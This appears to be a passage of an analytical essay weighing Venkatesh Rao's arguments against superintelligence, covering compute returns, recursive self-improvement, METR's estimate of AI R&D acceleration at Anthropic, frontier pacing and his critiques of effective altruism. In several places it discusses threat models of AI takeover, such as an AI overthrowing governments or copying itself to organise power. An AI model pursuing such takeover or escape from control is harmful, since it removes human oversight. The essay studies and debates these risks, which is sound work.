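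Some researchers expect much more from disembodied systems. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argued that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. He gave a one-in-three chance that an AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, unless progress slows.

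### Computing power as a "meta knob"

Rao's best reason for doubting forecasts like this is that the machine couldn't do what they describe. In his reply to Byrnes, he said that people who fear AI treat computing power as a "meta knob" they can turn to give a machine as much agency as they like. He thinks the hard part is dealing with the world. "Computation is a powerful force," he wrote, "but reality is more powerful." A hundred times the computing power wouldn't make an agent a hundred times more effective, and he suspects the benefits level off at a point humans have nearly reached. This might be why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter.

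Of the two claims, only the claim that effectiveness levels off would make people safe. If effectiveness grew with the square root of computing power, an agent with a hundred times the computing power would be ten times as effective, which is far from proportional but still alarming. Byrnes's third option requires a ceiling on effectiveness that is close to the human level.

Rao's evidence that intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level is weak. Engineers don't face the limits on brain size that evolution did. In the 2021 thread, Rao also cited the "sad or unimpressive" lives of people with record IQs as a sign that intelligence has diminishing returns. But a few tweets earlier he had dismissed IQ as a silly foundation for thinking about AI, and his examples are individuals who couldn't copy themselves. A critic in the comments argued that most people couldn't take over a government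 because they couldn't organise enough others without getting arrested, whereas a program can organise copies of itself.

Rao answered the concern about AI copying itself by calling "instant self-replication" a scare phrase and arguing that machines don't spread through matter the way bacteria spread through a petri dish. He is right about factories and robots, which take time to build. Software copies much faster, though every copy still needs a computer to run on.

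### AI that speeds up AI research

Fast takeoff is often described in terms that Rao would object to. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises I. J. Good's idea that the smarter an AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter still. "Smarter" here sounds like a single quantity. In a discussion with Patel, Erdil described the loop without using such a quantity. In his version, AI researchers have a fixed pool of computers and a roughly fixed amount of data. Better AI uses the pool more efficiently to do AI research, which produces better AI, and so on until the gains run out.

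Patel accepts that AI research is a narrow skill. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but can't edit his videos. He still expects narrow progress in AI research to make AI better at everything else. As evidence, he cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers invented to improve machine translation and which turned out to be good at generating images too. Patel explains this by saying that intelligence is general, which Rao denies. But the example is evidence that gains carry over between fields even if Patel's explanation is wrong.

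Whether the loop runs away depends on how quickly research gets harder. In a made-up example, AI software takes 12 months to become twice as good. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the next two take 6 and 3 months, and all the doublings, including the first, fit into 24 months unless something stops them. If each takes one and a half times as long as the last, the series is 12, 18, 27 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing the research. So Rao could be right that returns diminish but wrong about takeoff, because faster researchers might make up for harder problems.

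The best evidence about the early part of this loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR investigated for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models didn't explain the acceleration.

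Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

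METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further, a finding Mowshowitz (2026) highlights in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This finding is the most relevant to Rao's argument, and it counts against a ceiling on AI research just above the human level. We can infer much less from it about a ceiling on what an agent can achieve in the wider world, because most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A researcher can score a coding task in minutes, but it takes far longer to find out whether a political strategy has worked.

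Patel thinks AI research is mostly the kind of work that can be scored. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he points out that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask profound new questions, and that AI companies care less about such questions than about whether a training method works. He also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude was leading more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Earlier in the year, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

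Erdil expects a longer wait from much the same evidence. In the discussion with Patel, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that the software loop can run for long on a fixed supply of computers and data. His doubt is close to Rao's point about computation and reality, but Erdil treats the question as one that evidence could settle, and his estimate is far higher than Rao's comparison with discovering that ghosts are real would suggest.

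## What does Rao put in place of superintelligence, and how has his view changed?

Rao proposed an alternative to superintelligence before he wrote his long case against it. His May 2021 essay "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence" describes AI in terms of time instead of intelligence. He argues that a trained model draws on more experience than anyone could collect in many lifetimes, and that people can attach that experience to their own minds as a prosthesis. He calls this "artificial time", and he calls the vast span that the machines draw on "superhistory". In his June 2021 thread, he presented the idea as a "chemistry, not alchemy" perspective on AI that didn't need the spiritual hopes he thought people had attached to the subject.

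### How a chess player gets to be 200 years old

The idea starts from a 2009 Google paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. Rao takes its lesson to be that a simple algorithm with more data beats a complex one with less. Once storage was cheap enough to keep almost everything, machine learning could make use of the pile, and it does so in two stages:

1. In training, very powerful computers digest a huge amount of data into a model. This is expensive.
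2. In use, which engineers call inference, the model applies what it has digested to new situations. This is cheap, and Rao noted that a smartphone could often manage it.

So a company can pay once to gather thousands of years' worth of experience, and other people can then use it on ordinary devices.

People can't pass raw experience to each other. Someone who reads Rao's essay gets the conclusions he drew from his reading, but not everything he read. But thousands of self-driving cars can pool their raw recordings and learn from far more miles than any one person will ever drive.

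Rao's main example is Magnus Carlsen, who beat Viswanathan Anand in their 2013 chess match. Carlsen was 21 years younger, but he had grown up playing against chess programs. Rao, who says he isn't a chess player, gathered from the commentary that Carlsen kept playing in positions where human tradition would suggest giving up. He calls Carlsen a "latent centaur", after "centaur chess", in which teams of a human and an AI play each other. Carlsen plays alone, but machines helped form his style. Rao suggests that Carlsen may be "really 200 years old", and that whoever unseats him will be 2,000. Rao, then 46, applied the same reasoning to himself. A language model had been trained on more text than he could read in a thousand years, so with its help he might write like a 1,046-year-old.

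He then admits that he made up these numbers "for rhetorical effect". He says it isn't clear what it means for Carlsen to be 200 in this sense, but he thinks someone could find a systematic way to estimate a person's "centaur age" from the skills they practise with computers.

### Are years of experience another single scale?

Rao's measure, years of experience, is a scalar. He uses it to rank one player above another, with 2,000 years above 200. A year later he accused people who fear AI of counting something, such as how many moves ahead a player looks, and then treating the count as intelligence. He had come close to making the same mistake with years of experience.

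Rao partly avoids treating intelligence as a single quantity. Centaur age applies to a particular skill, so Carlsen is 200 at chess but might be an ordinary young man at everything else. It also measures how much someone has taken in rather than how clever they are. Rao felt older than his 83-year-old father because he had used Google for two decades, but he said he wasn't smarter than his father.

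The harder problem is deciding what counts as a year, because Rao discounts heavily for repetition. A town of 10,000 people lives a million years in a century, but he guesses that this amounts to about 230 years of real experience, since everyone there lives in much the same way. He puts all of human history at tens of thousands of years and the average person's contribution at about five minutes. Those last two figures are inconsistent, since if about 100 billion people have ever lived, five minutes each makes nearly a million years. The inconsistency hardly matters because Rao never meant the figures seriously, but a serious version would need a rule for when one life repeats another. Two farmers' lives might look identical to someone studying chess but quite different to someone studying soil. The size of the discount therefore depends on what the experience is for, much as Legg and Hutter's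 score depends on the choice of reference machine.

Experience also can't fully replace intelligence in Rao's account, because systems can learn different amounts from the same data. Suppose two programs receive the same million games of Go. One stores them in a table and looks up positions, and the other finds patterns it can apply to positions it has never seen. They have the same artificial age, but the second plays much better. Rao describes the history of machine learning as a series of "increasingly mathematically powerful frameworks" that digest more data with less supervision. How well a system digests its data is a large part of what people mean by its intelligence.

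Some kinds of artificial time are also much easier to make than others. Rao pointed out that AlphaGo Zero did better by ignoring human games and playing against itself. He expected a similar method to rid AI of the biases it picks up from human hiring records. Somebody would turn job interviews into a game like Go, and the AI would start picking surprising candidates who went on to do brilliantly. But a computer can play millions of games of Go in a few days, and the rules settle who won each one. An employer has to wait months or years to find out whether a hire was good, and employers disagree about what "good" means. This difference supports Rao's broader view that ability in one field needn't spread to others, but it also makes his forecast about hiring look far too optimistic.

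### Who gets to use the extra years?

Superhistory is a more cheerful idea than superintelligence, but the two are more alike than their names suggest. Rao says that machines gain decades of experience in a week, or perhaps centuries in an hour. MIRI draws the opposite conclusion from a similar idea, a nation of machine scientists who live whole lifetimes in days. Neither idea depends on a general scale of intelligence. They differ in how the time is used, since Rao's machines gain their experience through training, while MIRI's scientists think and invent.

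Rao's version is hopeful because he assumes that people will be the ones using the experience. He tells the reader that they are not witnessing the rise of superintelligence but "living as an agent being augmented by supertime". The gap in cost between training and use doesn't guarantee this. If a trained model is cheap to run, a person can use it, but so can another program, and a company can run thousands of copies with nobody supervising each one. Chess isn't an encouraging example either. Carlsen's training helped him beat other humans, but Rao observes that computers are so far ahead that playing against them is no fun.

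Rao saw some of this in 2021. He wrote that AIs were beginning to make decisions in areas that had never existed for humans, where people had no experience to contribute and might "at best" participate. He seems to have found this exciting, and he didn't ask who would be in charge there.

### From human minds with attachments to a cell with AI in the middle

Rao's view of human data has changed more than his view of intelligence. In 2021 he thought people's lives were so repetitive that they contained little information, and he expected AI to outgrow human data by learning from sensors and from its own play. He still dismissed the internet as a junk-heap in 2022. He softened that view the next year in *Text is All You Need*, and by September 2026 he was calling the same material the "decisive enabling resource" for language models.

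That description comes from *Our Eukaryotic Moment* (Rao, 2026), where Rao lists books, forums, code, fan fiction, arguments and jokes among the things that made AI possible. He says AI developed within human culture and still depends on it, so it hasn't arrived as an alien intelligence from outside. In 2021 he had expected the "growing non-humanness" of AI to overwhelm the biases it inherited from people. His emphasis has almost reversed, though the two views aren't flatly contradictory, since a system can develop from human text and later move beyond it.

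Rao's wording needs some caution from this point on. He tells readers that since 5 September 2026 he has used AI at every stage of his newsletter, including the writing, and that they should assume some AI involvement in everything there. The essays appear under his name, so it is reasonable to hold him to the views in them. But a particular phrase may not be his, and a small change in wording is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it would have been in 2022.

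Rao's new comparison comes from biology. Roughly two billion years ago, a simple cell took in a bacterium that was unusually good at producing energy, and the two formed a permanent partnership. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria in our cells. During the same long transition, the cell's genetic material became enclosed in a nucleus. The result was the eukaryotic cell, from which whales, mushrooms and people descend. Rao thinks human culture may be going through a similar change, with AI as the nucleus and humans as the mitochondria.

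The comparison with eukaryotes replaces "more intelligent" with "differently organised". Rao stresses that eukaryotes weren't just better bacteria, and that they came from several innovations, whose order biologists still dispute, rather than from one sharp threshold. That is very different from foom. In 2021 Rao treated AI as an attachment to the human mind, but he now treats humans as a component of something with AI at its centre. He suspects that some future of this sort is unavoidable, though he doesn't argue for that in the essay, and he says it isn't obviously good or bad.

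The comparison with mitochondria would probably sound bad to people who worry about AI, because mitochondria have lost most of their original genes and can't survive outside the cell. If humans came to depend on AI to that extent, they would have lost control of their future without any machine having a "super" version of a human trait, so Rao's old test would class this fear as an ordinary one. Unlike a bridge collapse, though, this loss of control may involve no moment of failure for engineers to study. The comparison also fits poorly with Rao's interview with Sheffield, in which he adopted the phrase "normal technology", because it likens AI to the origin of complex life, a far larger change than one would expect from a normal technology such as vaccines.

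Rao still doesn't accept the special risk that he rejected in 2022. In *Our Eukaryotic Moment* he calls "super" and "general" vague and ill-posed adjectives and compares them to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers added to keep the Earth at the centre of their models. But his complaint about the question of doom has softened. He now says that people rush to ask whether AI will destroy humanity before they have worked out what AI is, and that the answers will almost certainly be easier to find in a better frame. In 2022 he called most talk of this kind nonsense, which would mean that the question has no answer. If the question is only premature, somebody should eventually answer it, and the answer could be yes.

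### Does Rao want to slow AI down?

The day after the eukaryote essay, Rao (2026) published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, an argument for slowing down that O'Reilly later republished. An accelerationist wants technology to advance quickly. The subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying about not fumbling. In it, Rao recommends slowness for the sake of speed and doesn't mention survival.

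Pacing was already under active discussion by then. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe an open letter from late July in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues use "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a country or group of countries. Their own concern is existential risk, but they say there are many reasons to want pacing.

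So Rao can argue for pacing without sharing MIRI's fears. A government might want time to fix security holes, or to let courts and employers catch up, and these are ordinary risks by his definition. Pacing also conflicts less with his 2021 essay than it might seem to. He wrote there that slowing AIs down to the speed of human institutions would defeat the purpose of having them, but he was talking about how organisations use AI, not how fast companies build more capable models. Someone could want AI to work at full speed inside a company and still want the next model to come later.

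Rao's objection to a single scale creates a practical difficulty for any pacing rule. If a law applies to AIs "above a specified capability level", someone has to say how to measure that level. A regulator who agreed with Rao could list abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or doing AI research without help, and set a limit for each. This would work without a definition of general intelligence, and it might work better than a single limit, since a model with a low average score could still be dangerously good at one thing.

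### Effective altruism as a second problem

Four days later Rao turned to the people who had done most to make AI risk a public issue. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. In *EA Safety*, Rao uses "the EA formation" to mean something much larger that includes philanthropy, rationalism, research on existential risk, AI safety, AI governance, parts of the AI industry, and longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. He states his complaint in the subtitle: "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems."

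Rao says he used to regard the rationalists as mostly harmless and ignorable, which is how he believes they regarded him. He now thinks they have too much influence to ignore and that someone needs to check their power. He doesn't accuse them of bad motives. He thinks they are good at expressing doubt within a model but bad at questioning the model itself. A rationalist might carefully lower an estimate from 80 per cent to 60 without asking whether the thing they are estimating makes sense, or whether another discipline or moral tradition would reveal something the model leaves out.

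In 2022 Rao objected to measuring minds on a single scale, and in 2026 he makes the same objection about values. "Genuine pluralism begins where commensuration fails", he writes, where commensuration means measuring things on a common scale. Effective altruists do often compare very different goods, such as a life saved now and a slightly lower chance of extinction later, and the result can depend heavily on how they convert one into the other.

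The criticism is a fair warning about method. For example, we can't tell from MIRI's figure for the chance of extinction how far it would fall if the concepts behind it turned out to be muddled. But the same doubt applies to Rao's models. His comparison with ghosts depended on his own theory of how selves form, and he has since changed his mind about some of the materials. If nobody understands what AI is, we have reason to distrust confident reassurance as well as confident alarm.

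His category is also very broad. It includes people who disagree about how fast takeoff would be and how likely extinction is, so showing that they share a style of reasoning doesn't refute any of them. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, for instance, has to be judged on METR's data. The institutional worry can still be valid, because a group that influences companies, charities and regulators deserves scrutiny even if its forecasts are right.

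### Is intelligence more like gold or like food?

In October Rao compared AI panic with an old economic mistake. Rao (2026), in *Cognitive Mercantilism*, draws on *The Relentless Revolution*, Joyce Appleby's history of capitalism. Before capitalism, in her account, most European statesmen believed that wealth was a limited stock of land and precious metal, so one country could gain only if another lost. Rao picks out four beliefs from this period and finds a modern version of each:

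| Belief about wealth | Rao's version for intelligence |
|---|---|
| There is a fixed amount, and states should hoard it. | It sits in a limited number of clever brains, and companies and countries should hoard those. |
| Elites must govern the poor, who can't be trusted with freedom. | Clever people must govern the rest, who can't be trusted to think for themselves. |
| Controlling supply is what matters, and demand from ordinary people hardly counts. | Controlling brains and AI models is what matters, and ordinary people only consume what they are given. |
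| Most people are fit only for farm work. | Most people are fit only for simple mental work, and automation would make them useless. |

Rao thinks the fourth belief will prove wrong again, as it did when farming stopped needing most of the population. People found other things to do and had more to eat. Rao says he can barely keep a houseplant alive but can buy a variety of food that would have astonished a peasant. In the same way, most people may soon consume a great deal of intelligence without producing much of it.

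The food comparison leaves out how people pay. Rao can buy food without farming because someone pays him for other work. Appleby reports that Britons raised their working year from about 250 days to 300 before the Industrial Revolution, largely because they wanted tea, sugar, tobacco and colourful cottons, so they became consumers by selling more of their labour. If AI can do most of the work that people might move into, they will need another source of income, such as a share in the companies or a payment from the state. Rao could still be right about the outcome, but the history he cites doesn't establish it.

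The essay also addresses a different fear from MIRI's. Cognitive mercantilists worry that intelligence will be scarce or fall into the wrong hands, while MIRI worries that there will be an enormous amount of it serving goals nobody chose. Someone could agree with Rao that intelligence isn't a fixed stock and be more frightened as a result. In MIRI's argument, land, energy and matter stay limited, and more abundant intelligence would only increase the competition for them.

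Rao's objection to a single scale still holds, though his language has become looser. In 2022 he doubted that "intelligence" named a coherent trait. Now he writes of people producing and consuming it, which makes it sound like something we could measure. He can defend this, because a country can produce more food this year than last without anyone having to rank cabbages against bread. But economists do use prices to add cabbages and bread together, and companies already sell the work of AI models by the unit. Those prices, however, rank models only by what buyers will pay, which may have little to do with what a model could do if it were pursuing an aim of its own.
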